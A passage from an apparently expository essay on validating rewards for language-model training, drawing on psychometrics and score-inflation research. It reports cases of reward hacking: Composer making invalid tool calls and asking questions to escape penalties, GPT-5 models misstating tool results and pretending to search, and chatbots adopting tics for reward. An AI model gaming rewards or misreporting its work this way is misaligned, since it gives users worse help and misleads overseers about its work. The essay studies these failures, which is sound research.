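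The goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart to close a conversation on a warm note, which makes farewells common among the responses that received one. This is a causal Goodhart effect, since a farewell may accompany a satisfying conversation without making it satisfying. Response length hardly changed. The researchers had checked beforehand that the Love reward was only weakly correlated with length, and the covariance law predicts little change in that case.

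The Love reward accurately predicted how often users would give Love reactions. Across ten earlier models that had not trained on it directly, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions in live tests. It also correctly predicted that the new versions would receive more of them. The reward failed because a Love reaction did not reliably mean that the user was satisfied, and no test of how well the reward predicted Love reactions could have revealed that.

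Another Meta team used such signals more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of models for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built predictors of several user reactions but eventually used only two, which predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. These two only helped to select examples for fine-tuning. The main reward in reinforcement learning came from trained annotators' preferences, and the team removed comparisons in which the two responses differed too much in length or number of emojis. The team considers it an open question how to use user signals effectively in reinforcement learning.

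### Tracing the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a stranger habit to its source. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further until GPT-5.4 produced an even bigger increase.

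Mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The personality's system prompt, which asked for playful language, was part of the reason. But the prompt could not easily explain why the mentions increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

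The team then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit. By the covariance law, training depends on comparisons within the same task.

The comparison does not show that the word itself raised the reward. Outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to the playfulness. Scoring each output again with the creature deleted would have measured the word's effect. The habit could have spread either way, but the fix depends on the cause, because a reward that gives higher scores to playfulness in general may encourage some other tic once the goblins are gone.

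The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though from a much lower level without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. Some other influence on both conditions could have produced the same pattern, and OpenAI did not report a training run without the Nerdy reward that would rule this out.

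The habit could also pass to later models, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. A habit produced by a reward can therefore outlast the reward, and an audit of only the current model's rewards could miss where the habit came from.

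OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's responses dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before these fixes, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to its Codex prompt. The drop in March confirms that most of the goblin mentions were in Nerdy conversations. A later model trained without the reward would provide stronger evidence about the reward's effect.

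Few people listing features to test before training would have thought of goblins. Once someone suggested the word, testing it required only existing outputs and their scores.

### Escaping a bad score

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to it, and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two failures that they traced to details of how the reward worked.

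Cursor's coding model, Composer, calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1. A task with a 20 percent chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call avoids any penalty because the example is discarded. Training never reinforced invalid calls directly, but it made valid attempts that failed less likely, so invalid calls presumably became more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

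The other failure involved the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits to the code. A clarifying question contains no edit, so it could not lose points for a bad one. Composer started asking questions when an edit was risky, and the share of responses with edits fell. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited their number. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the formula. The small chatbots similarly learned from the Llama reward to deflect factual questions.

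In both cases, a developer could have found the flaw by checking what score the model gets for doing nothing useful. The diagnoses are more convincing than OpenAI's account of GPT-4o because each names a specific rule that would create the incentive. But Jackson and colleagues don't report how often the broken calls occurred or compare the model with one trained under the corrected rule alone.

### Formatting in released checkpoints

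Outsiders can check some claims about deployed models when a developer releases the weights from each stage of training. Wang, Du and colleagues ran such checks on three models from the Allen Institute for AI, Tulu 3 (8 billion parameters), OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 (7 billion each). All three learned first from example answers, then from preferences between answers through DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model, and finally from rewards that a program can verify.

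The researchers generated one answer to each of 1,000 prompts at every stage and used simple rules to detect formatting. During the preference stage, the share of answers with formatting rose by 24 percentage points in Tulu 3, 23 in OLMo 2 and 15 in OLMo 3. It stayed flat during the final stage. With 1,000 prompts, chance would typically shift these changes by only about 2 percentage points.

A limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 41 percent of OLMo 3's answers after the preference stage, which could have distorted the counts. Repeating the measurement with a limit of 3,400 tokens reduced that share to 26 percent and changed the measured rise in formatting by at most 0.007 in any of the three models.

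One would expect this pattern if people or models that compare answers favour formatting, while a program that checks correctness ignores it. But the stages also use different data and training methods, and always come in the same order. The final stage may have left formatting unchanged because its reward ignored formatting, or because that stage changed the model's general style very little. Running the stages in a different order, or training on both kinds of reward from the same checkpoint, would help separate these explanations.

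### Behaviours with no named reward

Most changes in deployed models never get a published diagnosis. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used language models to label problems in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. This table shows how often three of them occurred per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
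|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The researchers call the last behaviour a new form of reward hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, but they don't name the reward that caused it or trace the other two behaviours to a reward. The published diagnoses therefore over-represent habits that users notice and engineers can easily count. A reward that made answers slightly less accurate would be much harder to trace than one that made them mention goblins often.

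Developers can look for such changes before release without knowing which reward to suspect. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and searched the results for unfamiliar problems. A retrospective test showed that this method would have revealed the calculator trick before GPT-5.1 launched. The method was less reliable at predicting how often problems would occur. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the actual rate, mainly because the simulated setting did not match the real one.

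Their data also suggest caution about comparing counts from before and after a launch. A typical behaviour's rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although system prompt updates may explain some of the variation within a deployment. The behaviours that varied most changed more between models. The 175 percent rise in mentions of goblins after GPT-5.1 is therefore weak evidence by itself that training was responsible. OpenAI's comparison of scores for the same task is much stronger evidence, because changes in users or their questions can't explain a difference in those scores.

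## What psychometrics means by validity, applied to a reward

Meta's Love reward predicted almost perfectly how often users would react with a heart, but the chatbot trained on it learned to say goodbye too often. Psychometricians would say that the reward had good predictive validity, because its scores matched a later outcome, but lacked construct validity as a measure of satisfaction, which the hearts were supposed to indicate. Since the 1950s, they have debated how to establish construct validity when no observable outcome can settle the matter, and developers face the same problem when they choose a reward.

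### Validation without a criterion

The usual way to validate a test is to correlate it with a criterion, such as later job performance. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addresses the case where no criterion is good enough. In one of its examples, a psychologist checks a test of rigidity against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has called one easygoing patient rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. The rating and the test are both patchy samples of the trait, so treating either one as the standard for the other is arbitrary. A gold reward has the same problem as a criterion, because it is usually just a larger model with its own flaws.

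Cronbach and Meehl proposed validating a test by testing a theory about what it measures. In such a theory, a construct such as anxiety belongs to a network of laws, which they called a nomological network, that connects it to other constructs and to things people can observe. In their hypothetical example, a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety correlates 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after they hear they failed an exam. If the test measured academic ambition instead, it should also correlate with social class and career aims, but it doesn't. Together, these high and low correlations support the anxiety interpretation better than any one of them could alone.

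A claim that a reward measures helpfulness implies a similar list of predictions. People who follow high-scoring answers should finish their tasks more often. The score should fall when someone replaces a correct step with a wrong one and stay the same when someone turns a bulleted list into a paragraph with the same content.

If a prediction fails, the reward may not measure helpfulness, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test. For example, one might expect reward models that penalize padding to prefer shorter answers. Fein and colleagues' Skywork models did not prefer them, and the theory is probably wrong, because a longer answer need not be padded.

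Cronbach and Meehl also describe a way to check validity that resembles reinforcement learning, in which pupils are coached for an intelligence test. The test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if the pupils' schoolwork improves along with their scores, and little if only the scores improve. Training a policy on a reward corresponds to the coaching. Wang, Du and colleagues' capture index is a result of this kind, because it measures the share of the proxy gain that the gold reward does not match.

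They warned against expecting one number for construct validity, but showed how to set bounds. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. For a reward, the share of variance understates a flaw. By the covariance law, training that raises the reward by 1 standard deviation moves a feature by about r standard deviations, where r is the feature's correlation with the reward. If length correlates 0.1 with the reward, it explains only 1 percent of the variance in scores, but it would still rise by about a tenth of a standard deviation for every standard deviation of reward gained.

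A measure can become more trustworthy than the judgments it was built on. People first accepted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and now they trust thermometers more than that sense. A reward model that disagrees with its annotators could likewise be right, but ranking accuracy on the annotators' choices counts every disagreement as an error. Only evidence from elsewhere in the network, such as whether users' code ran, could show that the model was right.

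Psychology has often failed to meet this standard. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few researchers run the tests Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Consequences, arguments and causes

Samuel Messick treated validity as one overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of test scores. That judgment includes the consequences of the use. For a reward, the most important consequence is the policy it produces, so the same reward may be valid for comparing finished chatbots but not for training one.

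Messick counted a bad consequence against a test only if it came from construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. The goodbyes of Meta's chatbot would count. It is less clear whether the dark pictures that FLUX.1-dev produced when trained with UnifiedReward would, since the training algorithm partly caused them.

Validation of LLM judges is currently narrower. According to *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), users typically correlate a judge's scores with a reference metric, which covers only one aspect of validity. The paper proposes 45 questions for users to answer, including what the criteria miss, whose values they embed and what harm a wrong result could do. One question covers whether the judge is meant for data labelling, training or evaluation, but none covers how the scores will behave after a model has trained on them. On Messick's view, that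 would be the first consequence to consider for a reward.

Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, made validation more practical by treating it as an argument. The tester writes down every inference that leads from a performance to a decision, and then tests the most doubtful one first. For an LLM judge that serves as a reward, the argument might be:

- The judge applies its rubric correctly to the answer.
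- It would give about the same score on another run, or with a reworded rubric.
- Answers with higher scores are better for users.
- This will still be true of the answers that a policy gives after training on the scores.

If a developer considers these claims 95, 90, 80 and 50 percent likely, each given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 34 percent chance of holding. Making the judge apply its rubric perfectly would raise this only to 36 percent, while evidence that raised the last claim to 80 percent would raise it to 55 percent. Ranking accuracy on existing pairs mostly addresses the third claim. Under Kane's approach, the developer would put more effort into the fourth, for example by testing the reward on answers from policies that have already trained on similar rewards.

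Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that the concept had grown too broad. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other tests may be evidence of validity but do not define it, and the consequences of using the test are a separate matter.

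This means we can test a reward's validity directly with matched pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy, by checking whether the score changes. A reward that only counted words would fail, however well it correlated with informativeness, because adding information without adding words would not raise the score.

However, the causal definition is too permissive for training. Wang, Hao and colleagues' judges with planted flaws would meet it, because better answers did cause higher scores. But the word "empower" also raised scores, and the policies learned to use it. A training reward must also be largely unaffected by irrelevant features that the policy can change.

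Borsboom's definition of validity also requires that the attribute exist. Helpfulness may be a label for several qualities whose importance differs from user to user. If so, no score could be a valid measure of it, and a developer would do better to measure the separate qualities. The developer would then need to check that scores with different names measure different qualities.

### Three qualities and three methods

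*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) starts from the observation that every score reflects both a trait and a method of measuring it. It reprints data from the 1930s in which pupils rated their classmates, and the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably reflected a general liking or disliking of each classmate, which is known as a halo effect.

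A tester can separate trait from method by measuring several traits with each of several methods and correlating all the scores. The table shows invented correlations for three qualities of chatbot answers: helpfulness (H), factuality (F) and concision (C). A reward model and an LLM judge each score the three qualities separately. The third method is a set of rules that count the user's requests the answer covers, the names, dates and numbers that match a reference, and the words used, with fewer words scoring higher. The correlations are across answers to the same prompt, because training acts on the differences between those answers. Bold marks correlations between two methods' scores for the same quality.

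| | Reward model H | Reward model F | Reward model C | Judge H | Judge F | Judge C | Rule H | Rule F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model F | 0.56 | | | | | | | |
| Reward model C | 0.49 | 0.49 | | | | | | |
| Judge H | **0.57** | 0.28 | 0.21 | | | | | |
| Judge F | 0.33 | **0.36** | 0.21 | 0.48 | | | | |
| Judge C | 0.21 | 0.21 | **0.51** | 0.36 | 0.36 | | | |
| Rule H | **0.30** | 0.06 | 0.00 | **0.30** | 0.10 | 0.00 | | |
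| Rule F | 0.17 | **0.21** | 0.00 | 0.17 | **0.35** | 0.00 | 0.14 | |
| Rule C | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.45** | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.54** | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Campbell and Fiske first require the bold values to be clearly above zero. They are, so the methods agree to some extent about each quality. Each bold value should also exceed the correlations that either of its two scores has with a different quality measured by the other method. The reward model's factuality score passes narrowly, since it correlates 0.21 with the factuality rule and the model's helpfulness score correlates 0.17 with the same rule. The pattern of correlations among the qualities should also be the same everywhere, and it is, since helpfulness and factuality are the most closely related pair under every method.

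The bold values should be higher than the correlations between different traits scored by the same method, and the reward model's factuality score fails this comparison. It correlates 0.36 with the judge's factuality score and 0.21 with the rule's, but 0.56 with the reward model's own helpfulness score and 0.49 with its concision score. The score depends more on which method produced it than on how factual the answer is. Campbell and Fiske thought most tests of individual differences would fail the same comparison.

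The rules' scores correlate only 0.14 or 0.00 with one another, which suggests that the high correlations between qualities don't arise because good answers are good in every respect. If they did, the rules' scores should be highly correlated too. The rules aren't just too noisy to detect anything, because the concision rule correlates about 0.5 with the other two concision scores. Correlations between benchmark scores for finished models are similarly ambiguous. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kearns in which a simple common factor behind many benchmark scores mostly reflected model size.

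### The failure that the matrix predicts

The invented correlations come from a simple formula:

score = a × quality + b × habit + noise

The habit is anything that affects all scores from one method, such as a preference for polished prose. For the reward model, b is 0.7, and a is 0.6 for helpfulness, 0.3 for factuality and 0.5 for concision. The judge also has a habit, with b = 0.6, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the reward model's. The rules have no such habit.

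Suppose a developer adds up the reward model's three scores and trains on the total. By the covariance law, each standard deviation of gain in the total raises polish by about 0.85 standard deviations, helpfulness by 0.29, factuality by 0.22 and concision by 0.20. The likely failure is therefore prose that is much more polished but only slightly more helpful, factual and concise. All three scores would rise together, which could be mistaken for independent evidence of improvement. Changing the weights wouldn't help much, because all three scores reward polish.

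The developer might use the judge to check whether factuality improved. For each standard deviation of gain in the total, the judge's factuality score would rise by 0.36. Only about 0.11 of that would come from better facts, and the rest would come from the shared effect of polish on the judge's scores. The factuality rule's score would rise by 0.15, all of it from better facts.

The matrix contains a warning of this before any training. The reward model's helpfulness score correlates 0.21 with the judge's concision score. Because helpfulness and concision are unrelated and the methods are different, this correlation can only come from a bias that the reward model and the judge share. The reward model's helpfulness score has zero correlation with the concision rule. The factuality rule is therefore the better check on training, even though it agrees less with the reward model than the judge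 does. Choosing a held-out evaluator for its high agreement with the reward may favour one with the same flaw.

These forecasts assume that the relationships in the matrix persist during training, and they cover only the listed qualities. Campbell and Fiske point out that a tester can show that a measure differs from particular other traits but never from all of them. They also note that whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on the tester's purpose. If users value polish for its own sake, for example, it belongs in the matrix as a fourth quality.

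Sakhawat and colleagues have adapted Campbell and Fiske's matrix to the evaluation of language models. Their traits include instability, and their methods are ways of varying the test, such as paraphrasing or translating a prompt. They attribute a change in a model's answers to translation, not general instability, if the answers change a lot when the prompt is translated but hardly at all when it is paraphrased. This is a useful way to organize metrics, but their table assigns each kind of variation to only one trait, so it can't detect a halo effect. That requires measuring several traits by the same method, as in the original design.

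### Score inflation in schools

When governments reward or punish schools for their pupils' test results, teachers prepare pupils for the particular test, and scores can rise by more than the pupils' learning justifies. Education researchers call this score inflation. They usually detect it by checking whether the same gain appears on an audit test, which covers similar material but has no consequences for the school.

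Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) did this in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* for a state test on which gains had been so large that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test used as the audit, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. By the capture index, more than half of the gain on the state test had no match on NAEP. The reading gap between white pupils and pupils of colour also narrowed on the state test but not on NAEP. In fourth-grade maths, Texas improved on NAEP by much more than the country as a whole, but its gains on the state test were larger still.

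Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, explain how inflation arises. They divide a test into elements, which include topics, question formats and anything else that affects performance. Each element has a test weight:

test weight = ∂(score) / ∂(performance on the element)

Each element of a test has a test weight, which is how much a small change in that element changes the score, and an inference weight, which is how much the element matters to what the score is supposed to represent. Scores can be inflated wherever the two weights differ. In a reward model, the change in reward when a whole feature is removed is close to a test weight, though it doesn't measure the effect of a small change.

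Teachers can exploit the difference between the weights by coaching pupils on unimportant details of the test. Questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, so one preparation book told pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil can get these questions right without understanding the theorem, much as a policy can satisfy a judge by adding a polite closing line.

Reallocation is harder to detect. Suppose a subject has four equally important topics, and the test covers only two. A teacher moves time to those two, and pupils gain 10 points on each but lose 4 on each of the others. The test score rises by 10 points, but mastery of the whole subject rises by only 3. The gains on the tested topics are real, so examining the test questions one by one would reveal nothing wrong. The equivalent in a reward is construct underrepresentation. A reward may pass every matched-pair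 test of the qualities it scores, while training on it reduces a quality it leaves out.

### Audit items inside the test

A separate audit test may cover somewhat different material, and pupils may not try hard when nothing depends on the result. It can also be noisy. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP from 2009 to 2024 and found that state results rose faster by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. But the reliability of NAEP's own two-year trends was only 0.49, so about half of the variation in them between states was error. In some cases, a suitably adjusted state trend estimated the true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP trend did. A developer who checks a policy with an excellent gold reward on a few hundred prompts may have the same problem with noise.

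Koretz and Béguin instead propose putting audit items inside the high-stakes test. Some audit items cover important content that the test normally leaves out. Others cover the usual content in an unfamiliar style, such as a Pythagoras question that allows a calculator and has an answer that isn't a whole number. If pupils improve on the familiar items but not on the audit items, their scores are probably inflated.

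Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tried this in New York, where gains on the eighth-grade maths test had been nearly seven times as large as those on NAEP. The audit items could be harder or easier than the ordinary ones, so a difference in scores between the two was little evidence of inflation by itself. The researchers therefore tested whether the difference was larger where test preparation was likely to be most intense, such as among pupils who had just missed the "proficient" mark the year before. It was larger in many of the trials, but a number of others showed no such pattern.

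A held-out reward serves as the audit test, and training could also include audit items. For example, a developer could set aside one prompt in twenty, score the answers to it without using the scores to update the policy, and compare the trend with that on ordinary prompts. Questions with false premises would be content items if the ordinary prompts contain few of them. For style items, another model could rewrite the policy's answers in plain prose before the reward scores them. Tiwari and colleagues did something similar after training, rephrasing their policy's solutions. As in New York, the developer should look at how the gap between audit and ordinary scores changes, because rewriting may lower the score of even a good answer.

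### Pupils and policies

The comparison with schools understates the danger in some ways. Pupils have limited time, most test preparation teaches them something, and their teachers care about more than the score. None of this restrains an optimizer. No exam board would give high marks to an almost blank paper, but one of Gadetsky and colleagues' policies earned about 0.65 for nearly empty replies. Score inflation in schools is therefore good evidence that pressure distorts measures, but a poor guide to how far a reward can be distorted.

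In other ways, developers have an easier task than schools. They can start several copies of a policy from the same weights, train each on a different reward and repeat the experiment, which schools can't do with children. A policy's performance also doesn't drop when a test has no consequences, as a student's can. The exception would be a policy that changes its behavior in response to signs that it is being graded, and the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured is a reason not to dismiss that possibility.

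The most serious objection is that optimization changes the population being measured. Traditional evidence of validity consists largely of correlations computed across the people who take a test, and it applies to similar people. For a reward, the corresponding population is the starting policy's answers. Campbell and Fiske's matrix could give strong evidence of validity for those answers but not apply to anything the policy writes after training.

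Koretz and Béguin describe a milder version of this in schools. When little depends on a test, a sample of topics can represent a whole subject, because pupils who are good at some topics tend to be good at the others. Heavy preparation weakens that link, so gains on the tested topics no longer predict gains on the rest. Measurement theory can therefore describe the problem, but the description doesn't predict when the link will break for a particular reward.

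When a developer repeats the validity study on later answers, a lower correlation between reward and quality can be a false alarm. Suppose the two are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.70, and only the top 1 percent of answers by reward remain. The correlation among those answers is about 0.29, even though the reward works exactly as before. Their rewards vary much less, so noise accounts for more of the variation in quality. The slope of quality on reward is a better guide because this selection doesn't change it. Quality still rises by 0.70 standard deviations for each standard deviation of reward, using the standard deviations of the full set of answers. If the slope has fallen towards zero or become negative, higher rewards no longer predict higher quality.

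Recent work on AI evaluation partly answers the objection. Chehbouni and colleagues adopt the view that a measure is adequate only for a particular purpose, user and set of circumstances. They ask whether evidence supports borrowed criteria in their new context, and whether there is a plan to maintain or retire an evaluation that changes over time. On this view, a validity study on the starting policy's answers is not evidence about the trained policy, and a developer should expect to repeat the study at later checkpoints. This is sound advice, but following it means partly giving up on testing a reward fully before a large run.

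Cronbach and Meehl cared about constructs because they support predictions about new situations, which suggests a more ambitious reply. A counsellor who knows only that a test predicts sweaty palms after a failed exam can say nothing about other situations, but one with good evidence that the test measures anxiety can predict behaviour in situations nobody has studied. Similarly, evidence about why a reward gives high scores should remain useful on new outputs for longer than a correlation does. If the score falls whenever someone inserts a factual error, in short and long answers, from weak and strong models, it will probably also fall for errors in a trained policy's answers. But the other causes of high scores also carry over to those answers, including any that were too rare in the audit sample for anyone to notice.

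## What psychometric studies of judges and reward models have found

In 2026, several groups analysed LLM judges with the statistics that psychometricians use to check exams and examiners. Most of these studies covered judges used to evaluate finished models. Developers also use such judges as rewards in training, where errors matter more because a policy can learn to exploit them.

### Reliable and wrong

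Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would remain if chance errors averaged out. If answers' long-run average scores have a variance of 4, and chance adds a variance of 1 to each single score, the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. A judge that only counted words would be perfectly reliable, because it would give an answer the same score every time, but it would not measure accuracy. In a reward, a repeatable error is worse than a random one because the policy can learn to exploit it.

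Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, found judges that were reliable in this sense but disagreed with people. Item response theory estimates a hidden trait, such as a pupil's ability, from responses to questions. Here the trait is the quality q of an output, and each wording of the judge's prompt acts as a question:

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(q − b)))

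The number b is the quality at which an output has a 50% chance of scoring at least k, and a measures how sharply that wording separates good outputs from bad ones. With q = 1 and b = 0.5, the probability of scoring at least k is 0.73 if a is 2 but only 0.56 if a is 0.5.

One study tested seven models as judges and varied each prompt with typos, line breaks or synonyms. Judges of generated images had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, above the usual minimum of 0.7, but their scores barely correlated with people's. For judges of text, that correlation was 0.2 to 0.5. The image judges were also very sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Training normally keeps the prompt fixed, so a developer who checked only reliability would have seen nothing wrong.

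### Statistics that describe the answers

Choi and colleagues treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that reliability also depends on how much the scored answers differ in quality. Zhu makes the same objection to three older statistics, which are tempting because they need no correct labels.

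The simplest is KR-20, which measures whether the elements of a checklist rank answers consistently:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

K is the number of elements and p is the share of answers that satisfy each one. Suppose a scorer makes no mistakes and half of the answers satisfy each of ten elements, so the sum of p(1 − p) is 2.5. If the total scores have a variance of 5, KR-20 is 0.56. If the answers are more alike and the variance is 3, KR-20 is 0.19, even though the scorer still makes no mistakes.

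The dependability index looks like the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision, but it is a ratio of squared distances:

index = (average squared distance of true scores from the pass mark) / (average squared distance of observed scores from the pass mark)

If every true score is 2 points from the pass mark and chance error has a variance of 2, the index is 4/6, or 0.67. If the errors are normally distributed, however, 92 percent of the decisions would be correct.

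Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the checklist as a random sample from a larger set of possible elements. Suppose an answer satisfies 60 percent of that larger set and the pass mark is 50 percent. On ten randomly chosen elements, the answer has a 17 percent chance of satisfying fewer than five and failing. That failure counts as an error even if the judge marked all ten elements correctly.

Zhu computed all three for Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked short science answers against ten-element checklists. Zhu had built the answers from known elements, so the correct marks were also available. The table uses a pass mark of five.

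| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Error-free marks |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Pass-or-fail decisions that were correct | 0.928 | 1 |

The judge did better than a scorer that never errs on two of the three statistics. In a simulation that kept the judge's error rate at 4.72 percent, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 when the only change was how much the answers differed in quality.

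Comparing the judge's marks with the correct ones was much more informative. The judge gave credit for 10.4 percent of missing elements but rejected only 0.1 percent of those present. In one answer about refrigerators, it gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Rewarding answers that omit a point weakens the policy's incentive to include it, so each line's error rate is a rough guide to which points the policy might leave out after training.

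The test was small, with 180 answers to 13 questions, and fairly easy, because the elements appeared in the answers word for word. It also left out 30 answers for which the judge's output was unreadable.

### Agreement on quality but not on hard cases

Exam boards use a many-facet Rasch model to separate the quality of a piece of work from the strictness of whoever marked it. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one to ratings of news summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. For any two neighbouring scores, c and c + 1,

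log(P(score is c + 1) / P(score is c)) = quality − severity − dimension − threshold

Quality is a property of the summary, and severity is a property of the rater. The dimension term is how hard it is to score well on a criterion, such as fluency. The threshold is how hard it is to move from a score of c to c + 1. For the step from 3 to 4, a quality of 1.5, a severity of 0.5, a dimension term of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.2 make the right side 0.5, so a 4 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 3. If the rater's severity were 1 point higher, a 4 would be only about 0.6 times as likely as a 3. In training, a judge's overall severity is mostly harmless, because it affects competing answers alike.

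Cong and colleagues compared human and machine ratings of 1,600 summaries from SummEval, which three experts and five crowd workers had rated on four dimensions. They had 17 open models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters rate the same summaries, then fitted separate Rasch models to the human and machine ratings. The machine panel distinguished the summaries more reliably than the human panel did (0.95 against 0.86), perhaps partly because it had more raters. But the two panels' quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers compared just the experts with the seven models that had at least 7 billion parameters.

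They then measured residual hardness, which is the average absolute gap between the ratings of a summary on one dimension and the ratings the Rasch model expects. If it expects 4.2, 3.8 and 4.0 from three raters who give 5, 2 and 4, the gaps are 0.8, 1.8 and 0, and the hardness is 0.87. The correlation between human and machine hardness was only 0.15, and it remained weak for the experts and larger models. The next table counts a case as hard if its hardness is above the panel's overall median.

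| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The LLM judges were least predictable when checking whether the article supported the summary. A reward built from these judges might therefore give a clearer signal about coherence than about factual support, and training on it might improve coherence more.

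The analysis can't show whether a policy would invent facts, because residual hardness doesn't indicate whether the ratings were too high or too low. It also misses some biases that the judges share. The Rasch model treats quality as whatever best explains the machine panel's ratings, so if all 17 judges rated polished prose higher on every dimension, it would count polish as quality. The multitrait-multimethod matrix can expose this halo effect by adding a different kind of measure.

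### Why more judges may add little

Shared errors also limit the benefit of asking several judges. If K judges have equally variable errors and each pair of errors has a correlation ρ, averaging their scores leaves this share of the error variance:

(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

Five judges with independent errors leave 20 percent. At a correlation of 0.95, they leave 96 percent.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured such correlations in juries that decide by majority vote. When the jury consisted of repeated samples from one Qwen3 model, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs of answers. For models from the company MiniMax, it was 0.66 to 0.71. The smallest Qwen3 model was right in 46.3 percent of cases with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five.

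That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding independent votes lowers accuracy when a judge is wrong more than half the time. The majority of five independent votes would have been right about 43 percent of the time. The same-model juries taken together provide stronger evidence. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the actual accuracy on LLMBar by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that used the measured correlation missed by 0.8. Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

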